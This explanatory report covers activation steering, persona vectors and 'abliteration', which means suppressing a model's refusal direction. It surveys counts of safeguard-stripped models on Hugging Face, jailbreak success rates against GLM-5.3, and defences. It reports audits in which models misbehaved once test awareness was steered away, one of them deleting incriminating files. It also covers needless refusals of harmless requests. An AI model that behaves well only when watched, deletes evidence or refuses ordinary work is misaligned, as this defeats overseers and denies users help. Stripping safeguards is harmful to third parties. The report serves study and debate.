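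Other features had effects that their labels didn't suggest. A feature active in discussions of gender bias raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. An anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration itself increased them by only 3.9%. A label describes the texts in which a feature is active, not necessarily the effect of amplifying it. Anthropic concluded that steering "may not yet be a reliable way" to make targeted changes. In a small comparison, ordinary prompts did about as well as steering.

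### Persona vectors

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues, working with Anthropic, returned to contrasting prompts and used a language model to write them. The user describes a trait, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and the model writes instructions that bring it out or suppress it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the persona vector is the difference between the average activations in the two cases. Rimsky and colleagues had used the same calculation.

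A persona vector can also measure a trait without changing anything. The program takes an activation h and computes how far it lies along the vector:

score = (h · v) / |v|

Here h · v means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, and |v| is the vector's length. In the cheerfulness example, the original activation scores −0.11, and steering at a strength of 0.5 raises the score to 0.35. A developer can track the score during a conversation, or compare it before and after fine-tuning.

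The comparison matters because fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a model's character. After Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, it began to express malicious views on unrelated subjects. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that Chen's team found persona vectors could predict and control such shifts.

Chen and colleagues also used the vectors to screen data before training. They compared the answers in a dataset with the answers the model would have given. If the dataset's answers scored much higher along the sycophancy vector, training on them was likely to make the model more sycophantic. The method flagged some examples that an AI judge had read and passed. The team used small Qwen and Llama models, so hobbyists could in principle screen a downloaded dataset the same way.

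*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors taken from early in pre-training still steered the finished model, and that post-training suppressed the traits mostly at the DPO stage. The paper concludes that pre-training creates the persona and post-training only adjusts its strength. The evidence fits that view but doesn't prove it, because a model could keep an old direction and also learn new ones.

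### Why hobbyists used it less

People can use control vectors without reporting it, so we can't count users the way we can count fine-tuned models on Hugging Face. The available evidence suggests that few people use them. Trollkotze's collection had six likes several months after it appeared, and llama.cpp later had to add control-vector support to the models that still lacked it, including Qwen3.5, in release b8416.

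The software was also awkward. In December 2024, somebody who used control vectors for creative writing filed a *Feature Request* (2024) with llama.cpp. The user had sliders for ornate versus simple language and for narration versus dialogue, but had to restart the server and reload the model after every adjustment, even though llama.cpp already let people adjust LoRA adapters while the model was running. The request received two comments, and no developer took it on. repeng also couldn't make vectors for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Many of the largest open models, including DeepSeek's R1, have that design.

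A more basic reason is that people can usually just ask a model to be cheerful. Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, compared ways of giving four open models an emotion. These are some of their results for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1:

| Method | Writing showed the emotion | Model chose the emotion when asked how it felt | Fluency (1–5) | Coherence (1–5) |
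|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with examples | 87.3% | 100% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Vector in two middle layers | 74.6% | 98.6% | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Strong vector in all layers | 92.4% | 33.8% | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 73.5% | 46.7% | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| DPO | 57.8% | 34.0% | 4.5 | 3.8 |

The prompt gave the best combination of emotion and readable text. Vectors allowed finer control of intensity, which explains why they appeal to a novelist using sliders. The fine-tuned models did no better than the steered ones, so hobbyists can't have preferred fine-tuning for its effect on mood. They more likely preferred it because fine-tuning can teach a model things it doesn't yet do well, such as following an unusual format or writing in a particular author's style, while a steering vector can only strengthen or weaken something already there. A fine-tuned model is also a complete set of weights that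 ordinary software can run, whereas a vector is an extra file that works only with the model it came from.

Steering had side effects too. Steering toward joy made the models more likely to accept false statements in a question and worse at protecting private information. Steering toward anger made them more toxic but better at protecting private information.

### Steering in safety audits

Models increasingly remark that they are being tested, and a model that behaves well in a test may do so because it has recognised the test. Labs couldn't use prompts to find out whether this was happening, because telling the model that the situation is real might only make it more suspicious. Steering can weaken the model's representation of being tested without changing the prompt.

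*Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (May 2025) used steering vectors to control open models' awareness of being tested. It found that this awareness significantly affected how safely the models behaved, and that the effect differed between models. The code is on Microsoft's GitHub account.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a similar experiment, conducted before the model's release in September 2025. Auditors gave the model 100 invented scenarios in which it could misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. It said in more than 80% of them that it might be in a test, and it misbehaved in none. The auditors then subtracted 14 vectors, one at a time. Ten were features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content", and four came from contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario"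 and "The following is a real scenario".

Subtracting any of the vectors made the model mention testing less often. Subtracting some of them also made it misbehave in at most 8 to 9% of scenarios, compared with about 11% for the older Claude Sonnet 4 without steering. Steering with ten randomly chosen features produced no misbehaviour, so strong steering in an arbitrary direction wasn't enough to cause it. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, the misbehaviour rate rose from zero to a few percent, and in a test about financial crimes it stayed at zero.

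These results suggest that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the tests, at least in some scenarios. But the steering may also have damaged the model's reasoning. In one case the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing the decision, which is unusual when Claude misbehaves without steering. Like Vogel, Anthropic chose the steering strengths by trial and error.

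Anthropic's description of the contrasting prompts cites no earlier work and doesn't mention repeng or llama.cpp. The company had little need for either project, because it had closer connections to the research. MacDiarmid had worked on activation addition, and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic co-wrote the paper by Rimsky and colleagues.

An outside contribution is easier to trace in the next audit, of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Tim Hua, a researcher in the MATS training programme for AI safety, had trained models to act differently in tests and then used steering to make them behave as if they weren't being tested. He wrote in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that the audit used prompts from his group's paper. This time, steering reduced the model's remarks about testing but had little effect on how often it misbehaved. Hua thought Anthropic should have steered several layers and tried to remove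 the remarks entirely. Another forum member replied that this might suppress something else, such as the model's willingness to say controversial things, and leave it still aware of being tested.

By 2026 Anthropic was also steering emotions. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Runjin Chen, one of the main authors, also worked on persona vectors. When Anthropic audited Claude Mythos Preview, vectors for positive emotions made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that model's system card. Like the results for joy in small open models, this suggests that steering a model towards cheerfulness can change its behaviour as well as its tone.

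When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its system card said that the company would make the model less effective at helping people build frontier AI, without notifying users. It listed steering vectors as one possible method, along with altering prompts and fine-tuning. The safeguard would have affected about 0.03% of traffic, according to jc-aiwiki's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*. *Behold Mythos!* reports that developers were furious, mainly about the secrecy. Two days after the release, a correction in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) said that Fable 5 would instead hand such requests to a weaker model and that Anthropic's apps would tell the user.

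## The refusal direction: a research finding and its spread

Few hobbyists took up steering vectors for mood or style, but many took up a related finding about refusals. When it appeared in spring 2024, hobbyists had already been making models that seldom refused for about a year. They deleted the refusals from collections of ChatGPT's answers and fine-tuned a base model on the rest. *what does abliteration actually cost*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, traces these models on Hugging Face back to at least 2023, when a hobbyist posted one with 13 billion weights.

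Filtering suited people who were going to fine-tune a base model anyway. It was less useful for official chat models such as Llama 2 Chat, because Meta had already trained refusals into the weights. Researchers showed in 2023 that further fine-tuning could remove these refusals, but this took suitable data and some computing power.

### The finding and its authors

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that refusal in 13 open chat models depended largely on one direction in the models' activations. Suppressing this direction made the models comply with harmful requests.

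Two people who worked at frontier labs helped write the paper that hobbyists now use to undo labs' safety training. The project came out of the MATS training programme, and neither lab appears to have run it. Nina Rimsky was at Anthropic and had led the earlier work on steering Llama 2 that the paper builds on. Neel Nanda, the last author, gave no affiliation but ran an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Andy Arditi was an independent researcher, and the other four authors were at ETH Zürich, the University of Maryland and MIT.

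The researchers published the result partly as a warning. They thought that tricking a chatbot into complying did only modest harm in 2024, but could do much more once models acted on their own in the world. They wrote that their findings showed "how defenseless current open-source chat models are", and hoped to inform the debate about releasing such models responsibly. They also wanted to show that studying a model's internals could have practical uses, and hobbyists soon put the finding to use.

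The team described its results on LessWrong in late April 2024, and the paper followed on 17 June. By then hobbyists had packaged the finding as code and posted modified versions of Llama 3. They called the process "abliteration", a blend of "ablate" and "obliterate". The transfer is well documented because the tools' developers cite the paper. Researchers have since adopted the term and now use it for Arditi's own method.

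### Counting the modified models

The most detailed count comes from the AI security company 10a Labs. For 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), published in September, researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 English, Chinese and Japanese terms and went through everything posted by 15 prolific accounts. This produced 17,727 candidates. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted them, rejected 30% as irrelevant, and left 12,360 repositories from January 2024 to early March 2026:

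| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Original modified models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies of modified models | 8,164 |
| Merges | 547 |
| Datasets for removing safeguards | 178 |

There are about 2.4 copies for each original, and most are quantized files. At least 1,055 accounts made originals, and 61% of those made only one. Copying is much more concentrated, and three accounts made 52% of the copies. Only 24% of the people who make modified models also post copies.

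Some of the copying has little to do with refusals, because people who quantize Hugging Face models in bulk will include modified ones. One of the three accounts belongs to a student who has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds. Of these, 364 are modified models, which is under 2%, although the study reports 6%.

The share of new repositories built on Chinese models rose from 1% in the first quarter of 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and has since stayed near half. Alibaba's Qwen family makes up 80% of the Chinese total. 10a Labs attributes the change to the supply of good open models rather than a preference for Chinese ones, since several of the most productive accounts still work mainly with Western models.

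Removing refusals this way required some knowledge of how language models work inside until November 2025, when a hobbyist released a free program that automated the process. Accounts had posted about 89 original models a month over the previous 22 months, and they posted about 338 a month over the next four and a half months.

The program can't explain the whole increase. It accounted for about 54% of new originals in early 2026, which would leave roughly 155 a month made in other ways, well above the old average of 89. Some of those 155 may also have come from the program, because a fifth of all the originals show no sign of how they were made. The old average covers almost two years in which the number of open models was growing, so monthly output just before the release was probably already above 89. The researchers also collected only what was online in early 2026, so they would have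 missed older models deleted before then.

No person checked GPT-5's sorting, and 10a Labs didn't measure how often it was wrong. The totals count repositories, so two uploads of the same weights count twice. The study also leaves out other hosting sites, such as China's ModelScope, and anything people share privately.

Other counts differ because they measure different things. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025), cited by 10a Labs, profiled 8,608 modified models and found that they complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. If that is typical, a model advertised as never refusing still refuses about a quarter of such requests. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article for the AI newsletter Transformer, reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags for removed safeguards. That figure depends on uploaders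 tagging their own models.

### What people build with them

10a Labs also searched GitHub and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend a modified model. General chatbots made up 37% of them, cybersecurity tools 16%, and document-processing programs 16%. GPT-5 labeled 411 of the applications (25%) "explicitly malicious".

That percentage is easy to misread because the category covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also "content that specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which can include legal content. The study found 257 cybersecurity tools and nine malware generators, so even if all of them were malicious, at least 145 of the 411 must be something else. The study labeled all the other applications "ambiguous" and apparently had no category for harmless ones, so a program that sorts documents counts as ambiguous if it runs on a modified model.

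An application on GitHub may also have no users besides its author. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark) in total, an average of seven each. The study is therefore much better evidence of what people chose to build and publish than of how much harm anyone did.

New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 in late 2025. The increase began in mid-2025, months before the automated program came out. 10a Labs links the increase to the spread of software that downloads and starts a model with one command. Developers seem to have needed an easy way to install a modified model more than they needed a wider choice of them.

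Companies take part in this trade too. One company sells access to 144 AI models, including ordinary ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It commissioned a well-known hobbyist to remove the refusals from a Mistral model. Hobbyists then made 73 compressed copies of the result, and 77 GitHub projects use either that model or the company's service. The company also sells access to a model that someone modified with the free automated program. Von Hippel's theory predicts that manufacturers will pick up what users invent. The manufacturer here was a small company with little reputation to lose, and none of the frontier labs has sold anything similar.

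### How labs test for the worst case

Frontier labs make models that don't refuse, but keep them private and use them for tests. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI assumed that somebody would remove their refusals, and tested how dangerous the larger model could become without them.

OpenAI used its own reinforcement learning software to simulate a technically skilled attacker with plenty of computing power. It first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity. Neither version reached "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI considers a risk of severe harm plausible enough to require strong safeguards. In one test, the model had to find mistakes in 52 laboratory procedures that scientists had written from experience. It and every other model tested scored below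 36.4%, the threshold for the top fifth of a group of experts.

OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biological material out of the pre-training data. This protects a model even after its refusals are removed, because the model never learned the material and an attacker would have to train it on that material.

The second question was whether the release would make open models more dangerous in biology. OpenAI concluded that it wouldn't, because on most tests at least one existing open model came close to the maliciously trained gpt-oss. In a test on planning biological attacks, OpenAI let its own models search the web, while the rival models had neither web access nor extra training. This should have made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, so the conclusion is probably sound.

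It is less reassuring as a general rule. OpenAI added Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot's Kimi K2 to the comparison when they came out during testing. If every developer measures its model against the latest open release, each can truthfully report a small increase even as the increases accumulate.

Outside reviewers, including the nonprofit evaluators METR and SecureBio, made 22 recommendations about the method. OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked most urgent.

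It is harder to say whether hobbyists caused any of this. The model card mentions "determined attackers" but not forums, and presents the tests as following from OpenAI's long-held view that developers should test how others might modify an open model. OpenAI had also used its method, which trains models to comply, on closed models whose weights no hobbyist has, such as the one behind ChatGPT agent. So OpenAI was reacting to the fact that people can modify open weights, which hobbyists had demonstrated thousands of times, but it appears to have developed its testing method in-house.

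### The dispute over GLM-5.3

A year later the question was more urgent, because open models had become much better at hacking. On 14 August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find security flaws. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic's Fable 5 scored lower.

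Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and gave selected security partners access first. It said it had built systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said that as far as they knew, this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying open weights. The news digest *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports both statements.

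Of Z.ai's three protections, only the training normally stays with the weights once somebody downloads them.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested the released model for Anthropic. Simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, but the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Stokel-Walker reports that GLM-5.3 also wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. After the researchers removed its safety restrictions, the model complied with every harmful request in a separate test.

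Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it benefits if people think open ones are dangerous. The claims about GLM-5.3's abilities have outside support, since the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model twelve days earlier. The comparison of safeguards partly reflects how the models are released, since Anthropic can screen requests to Claude and close accounts. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that the same abilities help people who defend computer systems.

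### Refusals that are harder to remove

Developers who want to release weights anyway need refusals that survive modification. In September 2026 Aashiq Muhamed, Mona Diab and Virginia Smith of Carnegie Mellon University proposed a defence called decoy direction optimization, which changes a finished model's weights before release. Voss (2026), in *LLM Security Tool Blocks 85% of Abliteration Attacks*, reports that the defence cut the success rate of the standard attack on Llama 3 from 85% to 1.8%, and kept it under 10% in six model families. It took far less computing to apply than defences that need further training.

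The automated program that hobbyists use was harder to stop. Its success rate fell from 88.7% to 18%, which is still high enough that someone who keeps trying on their own computer could succeed. The defence targets attacks on the refusal direction, so it may not help much against the older method of fine-tuning. It also can't protect models that people have already downloaded.

Even so, Muhamed and co-workers were clearly reacting to hobbyists. They designed a defence against a technique that hobbyists had made popular, and tested it against a hobbyist's program. No public evidence shows that any lab has used the defence in a release.

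### Needless refusals

Many people who use modified models say they only want to stop a model from refusing reasonable requests. They had a strong case in 2023, when Llama 2 Chat became notorious for refusing harmless questions, such as how to "kill" a computer process that had stopped responding. Its default system prompt included an explicit instruction to avoid harmful content, which may have contributed.

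By their own accounts, labs have since worked to reduce unnecessary refusals. In March 2024, Anthropic said its Claude 3 models were much less likely than earlier ones to refuse harmless requests that came close to its limits. Meta said in April that it had substantially reduced false refusals in Llama 3. In August 2025, OpenAI said that, starting with GPT-5, it was training its models to give as much help as the company considers safe instead of choosing between full compliance and a flat refusal.

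Claude 3 and Llama 3 both came out before Arditi's team posted its finding, so the finding's popularity with hobbyists can't have led the labs to reduce needless refusals in those models. Earlier hobbyist models trained on filtered data may have had some influence, but this is undocumented, and the labs' paying customers also disliked such refusals.

Some users have needs that a general-purpose lab is unlikely to meet. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) points out that soldiers have to understand terrorist tactics to defend against them, and argues that a model must not refuse a legitimate military question. The researchers built three sets of questions, which they believe are the first for measuring such refusals, tested 31 public models, and tried the hobbyists' approach on a military model of their own.

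Suppressing the refusal direction is a crude way to reduce needless refusals. Arditi and colleagues found that strengthening the same direction made models refuse harmless requests. Google's Gemma, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because some poses might strain the body. This suggests that sensible and needless refusals share much the same mechanism inside these models, so removing one kind will probably remove most of the other.

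### The argument over modified models

The main argument for removing refusals is about who should decide how a model behaves. The makers of one program that removes them write that model behaviour "should be decided by the people who deploy them", a line quoted in a blogger's critique of the program. Members of r/LocalLLaMA who complained of paternalism were making the same point. On this view, better-judged refusals would not meet the objection, because a company in another country would still have the final say over what people do with their own computers.

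The blogger replies that this treats safety training as paternalism without mentioning the people who might get hurt. The objection is fair when a third person is at risk, but weaker when somebody just wants a grim horror story, and that person needs the same kind of model.

Stokel-Walker spoke to the developer of another such program, who said that it "turns a model into an answering machine" and nothing more. Arditi's experiments partly support this description. With its default system prompt, the modified Llama 2 still declined most harmful requests, which suggests that it had lost its own tendency to refuse but still followed instructions. A company that deploys a modified model could therefore set some limits in the prompt, but a person who runs one at home also writes the prompt and can leave those limits out.

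Researchers also need models that don't refuse their test questions. When OpenAI ran biology tests on rival open models, it had to use jailbreak prompts to measure the models' knowledge rather than their willingness to help. A university group without access to a lab's private versions has the same problem, and one solution is an open model modified not to refuse.

A broader defence of open models as a whole is that they help prevent a mass concentration of power. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute told MIT Technology Review that this is the clearest argument for them, according to the summary in *Media Monitor* (2026). Someone can accept this argument and still want refusals left in place, but nobody has found a reliable way to release a model's weights while preventing users from removing its refusals.

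Critics worry most about people who couldn't have removed the safeguards themselves. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that the collection on Hugging Face is "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepts that determined criminals can modify a model on their own, but sees a large difference between that and offering finished models to everyone. 10a Labs found that applications multiplied once models became easy to install, which gives some support to his view because it suggests that convenience affects how many people use the models.

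There is little evidence of actual harm, partly because nobody else can see what people ask a model running on their own computer. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) calls the existing evidence anecdotal. Several people on X said that they had made pornography with modified models. According to the Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit, someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used one to research how much explosive it would take to destroy a building. The claim may be a boast, and a model's answer to such a question may be wrong. But the developer of a closed model could have seen the request and shut down the account.

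Much of the disagreement depends on how capable the models are. When Arditi and colleagues published their paper in 2024, a modified model could write offensive text and repeat information that people could mostly find elsewhere. By late 2026 a modified open model could write some working exploits, so the same change to a model's weights now has more serious consequences, as Arditi and colleagues had warned it might. When Stokel-Walker asked Arditi in November 2026 what to make of modified models, Arditi said, "I honestly feel a bit torn."

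## How much of what people use has been modified by hobbyists

Models with their refusals removed make up about half a percent of the repositories on Hugging Face, but repository counts are a poor measure of what people use. More than a billion people use AI, most of them through a few companies' closed products, whose weights hobbyists can't change. Companies that host open models mostly serve the version the original lab released. People who run an open model at home usually download a copy that somebody else converted, although whoever converts it normally tries not to change its behaviour.

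### What the numbers count

In August 2026 Hugging Face had 2.96 million public model repositories, and 1.5% of them received 99.2% of all downloads, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the company's summer report. About 86% had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. In March, Hugging Face (2026) had put that share at about half. If both figures were right, the number of models with at least 200 downloads would have dropped from about a million to about 430,000 in five months, so the two reports probably used different counting methods.

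The March report also attributes 49.6% of all downloads to the top 200 models. This looks like a misreading of *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), which gives that percentage for 2,875 models that were each in the top 200 during at least one week.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) explains that a download is any request for a model's files. A company that fetches a model once and serves it to a million customers adds one download, while an automated test that fetches the same files every day for a year adds 365. This is partly why small, old models have so many downloads. In the first seven months of 2026, people and programs downloaded all-MiniLM-L6-v2 1.55 billion times. It only turns sentences into lists of numbers that a search program can compare, so it can't hold a conversation.

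Counts of derivatives depend on who is counting and on what uploaders write in a model's description. In March, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen family, or more than 200,000 including every model tagged "Qwen". The figure in the summer report was 151,448, while Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 the same month, according to Fortune (2026).

Tokens served are a better measure of use, but only the company running a model can count them, so the counts leave out models on home computers. The number of users would be the most useful figure. Labs know how many people use their chatbots, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems each week at the start of 2026. Nobody has a comparable figure for people who run models at home.

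### Who uploads the models that people download

Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, used its internal download logs from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and ignored models with fewer than 200 downloads. This left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. Trained annotators then labelled the most popular models by hand. The table gives the share of downloads by type of uploader:

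| Uploader | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 69.2% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 37.0% |
| Unaffiliated users | 16.5% | 34.0% | 39.6% | 38.7% |
| Online communities | 0.0% | 7.9% | 3.8% | 9.6% |
| Universities | 9.6% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 9.2% |
| Nonprofits | 4.7% | 4.1% | 6.4% | 5.4% |

By 2025 unaffiliated users had slightly overtaken companies in downloads. But most of the change had happened by 2023, just after the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion, and much of it is unrelated to chatbots. Models that generate text received only about a fifth of downloads in 2025. One of the two most downloaded models of all time is adetailer, which an individual posted. It finds faces and hands in generated pictures so that another program can redraw them.

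The same researchers found that quantized models rose from 1.1% of downloads in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025. Over the same period, models trained with adapters or similar methods rose from 6.1% to 8.8%, and merged models fell from 3.8% to 1.3%. In March 2024, merged models held a third of the top 100 places on Hugging Face's leaderboard, but they received only 1.4% of downloads that year.

Much of the growth in quantization comes from accounts that repackage other people's models. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, lmstudio-community, which prepares files for a program that runs models at home, received 16.4% of downloads. Two similar accounts, one for image generation software and one for Apple computers, received 5.4% and 2.6%. Together the three received about 24%, while the official accounts of DeepSeek and Qwen received 14%. Longpre and colleagues compare these intermediaries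 to cloud providers because they turn a lab's release into something people can run.

Models made by supervised fine-tuning received 21% of downloads, and models that someone had modified at least twice received 7%. A lab's own chat model is usually a fine-tuned version of its base model, so it also counts as a derivative. The 21% therefore includes a lot of the labs' own work, and the hobbyists' share must be smaller.

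### A family of 147 models

Download counts don't show how one person's changes to a model pass to the next person. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied this using the descriptions of all 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face, linking each derivative to the model it came from.

One example is IBM's Granite 3.1, whose family had 147 models across five generations: the original and 146 derivatives. Of the 18 models derived directly from the original, five were fine-tuned and 13 were quantized. None of the quantized models had derivatives of their own. Only two of the fine-tuned models did, and the other 128 models in the family all descended from those two.

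Judging by the Granite family, most quantized copies are not modified further, while a popular fine-tuned model can become the starting point for many others. Anything the fine-tuner changed, such as how readily the model refuses, may then carry over to models whose makers never considered it. One such starting point could well be IBM's own chat version, since many people prefer to build on a model that already follows instructions, and in that case IBM made the choices that spread furthest.

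To see how traits change in such families, Laufer and colleagues turned each model's description into a list of numbers, one for each term, with less weight on terms that nearly every model has. They then compared two models' lists, a and b:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 if the terms appear in the same proportions in both lists and 0 if the lists have no terms in common. If each child changed a random 10% of its parent's traits, it would share 90% of them with the parent and about 81% with a sibling. Laufer and colleagues instead found that siblings were more alike than parent and child. Their explanation is that people who fine-tune the same model tend to change the same things.

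In 15% of the 320,065 cases where a parent model's licence could be compared with its child's, the two differed. The change was usually from a restrictive licence to a more permissive one, even where the original terms may not have allowed it. Google's Gemma licence, for example, bans certain uses, including sexual chatbots, and requires anyone who passes the model on to include the agreement. Gemma derivatives that changed licence most often switched to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such rules.

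Derivatives also often list only one or a few languages, most commonly English, while labs tend to list many for their original models. A derivative's model card, the page that describes it, was about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives had cards written at least partly by software.

These are changes in descriptions, not measured changes in behaviour. A model labelled English may still write good Italian, and two models with identical labels may refuse different requests. But people choosing a model can usually judge it only by its description, which becomes less informative with each generation.

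### Which models hobbyists build on

Lambert and Brand limited their count to about 1,500 of the main open language models, leaving out image generators and search models like all-MiniLM. They counted new fine-tuned models and adapters with more than five downloads, but excluded quantized copies in the common home formats. Their data is therefore the closest available to a record of which models hobbyists start from, although companies and researchers also make derivatives.

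The most popular source of new derivatives has changed twice. In December 2023, 57% came from Mistral's models. Meta's Llama peaked at 44% in August 2024. Qwen grew from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, when Llama was down to 11%. The summer report attributes Qwen's position to regular releases, a wide range of sizes and a permissive licence. Size matters because hobbyists need models that fit on their hardware, and models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three quarters of the downloads Lambert and Brand tracked.

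Qwen's total downloads are less certain. Fortune reported more than 3 billion in six months, but Lambert and Brand counted 153.6 million in February, and six months at that rate would give about 920 million. Downloads may have grown quickly after February, but the larger figure probably also includes models that Lambert and Brand left out.

People outside Qwen prepare nearly all the Qwen files that home users download. Hugging Face listed 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, the format that llama.cpp uses, and Qwen had published only 54 of them. According to the summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research, Unsloth is now the third most common source of derivatives on the site, after Qwen and Google. So hobbyists who fine-tune Qwen may be starting from Unsloth's copy of it.

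DeepSeek's models, by contrast, are usually too large for a home computer, and people have made relatively few derivatives of them. But in June 2025 two of them served up to 75.6% of the leading open models' tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models run by many companies. The open models that people use most through a host are therefore not the ones that hobbyists modify most.

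### Open models that companies host

OpenRouter's records are the main public evidence on hosted models. Researchers at OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz analysed more than 100 trillion tokens that had passed through the service (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, *State of AI*, 2025). By late 2025, open-weight models handled about a third of the tokens and closed models the rest.

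Open models have since taken the lead on OpenRouter. *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026), a page that tracks OpenRouter's daily figures, reports that among the ten largest labs, closed models led 60–40 in March 2026 and open models led by the same margin by mid-June. The investor Tunguz put the open share at 69.1% in early June.

But OpenRouter handles only 1–2% of the world's tokens, according to TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026). Aubakirova and colleagues call the service representative of how people use language models. Longpre and colleagues considered using its data but decided against it, because its users and choice of models are limited and its figures overrepresent models that are hard to get elsewhere. The second view is more convincing, because people who want to compare several open models have much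 more reason to use OpenRouter than people who want only ChatGPT.

The same problem may affect wider claims. Mozilla wrote in July 2026 that open models account for roughly a third of real-world AI use but 4% of the revenue. The usage figure matches OpenRouter's from late 2025 and may well come from it.

Few of the hosted tokens seem to come from models that hobbyists modified. Aubakirova and colleagues list the ten developers whose open models handled the most tokens between November 2024 and November 2025. Nine of them train their own models. The other is TNG, a German consulting company whose Chimera models are merges of DeepSeek models. TNG's models handled 1.13 trillion tokens, about 3% of the total for the ten, so merging reached a fair number of users through a company. No hobbyist's merges appear on the list. Google's models, in tenth place, handled 0.82 trillion tokens, so no individual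 fine-tuner could have handled more than that, although many small ones together could have.

Use of hosted open models looks more like activity on a hobbyist forum. Role-play made up about 52% of open models' tokens in 2025, and programming 15–20%. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that people choose open models for role-play because those models often have fewer content filters. Closed models' share of all role-play tokens fell from about 70% in May 2025 to 42% late in the year. Over the same period, the share of open models from outside China rose from 22% to 43%. These figures don't separate labs' own releases from versions that hobbyists fine-tuned for role-play, so the hobbyists' part in the shift is unknown.

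The 52% figure is rough. OpenRouter classified about 0.25% of prompts, using a Google tool that reads only the first 1,000 characters. The role-play category also includes adult content and some other creative dialogue. The sample covers only customers who agreed to the classification in return for a discount, so it may miss people with the most private conversations.

Token counts also give more weight to people who write long prompts. A programming request often contains more than 20,000 tokens of code, so one programmer can use more tokens than many people asking short questions. By late 2025, programming made up more than half of all tokens on OpenRouter, across open and closed models. Role-play's share of open models' tokens has probably fallen since, as more developers use open models for coding.

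### Who decides how a model behaves

Between the original training and the answer on the screen, several people or companies can change a model's behaviour. In a closed chatbot they all work for one company, while an open model may pass through the hands of people who have never met:

| What affects the answer | Closed chatbot | Open model hosted by a company | Open model at home |
|---|---|---|---|
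| Original training | The lab | The lab that released it | The lab that released it |
| Later fine-tuning or merging | The lab | Usually nobody, sometimes the company | Nobody, or whoever made the version the user picked |
| Quantization | The lab | The host | A repackager, or the user |
| Filters and account checks | The lab | The host or the company | Usually nobody |
| Application | The lab | The company | The makers of the program that runs the model |
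| System prompt | The lab, with room for the user's preferences | The company | The user, or the program's default |

Suppose a novelist asks a closed chatbot for a gruesome murder scene. The lab's training determines how readily and how well the model writes it. The lab's system prompt may add a rule about violence, and a separate filter may block the result. The novelist can explain that the scene is for a book, but can't change the training, the system prompt or the filter. If another company builds a writing app on the lab's model, that company writes the system prompt, but the lab still controls the weights and can refuse to serve the app.

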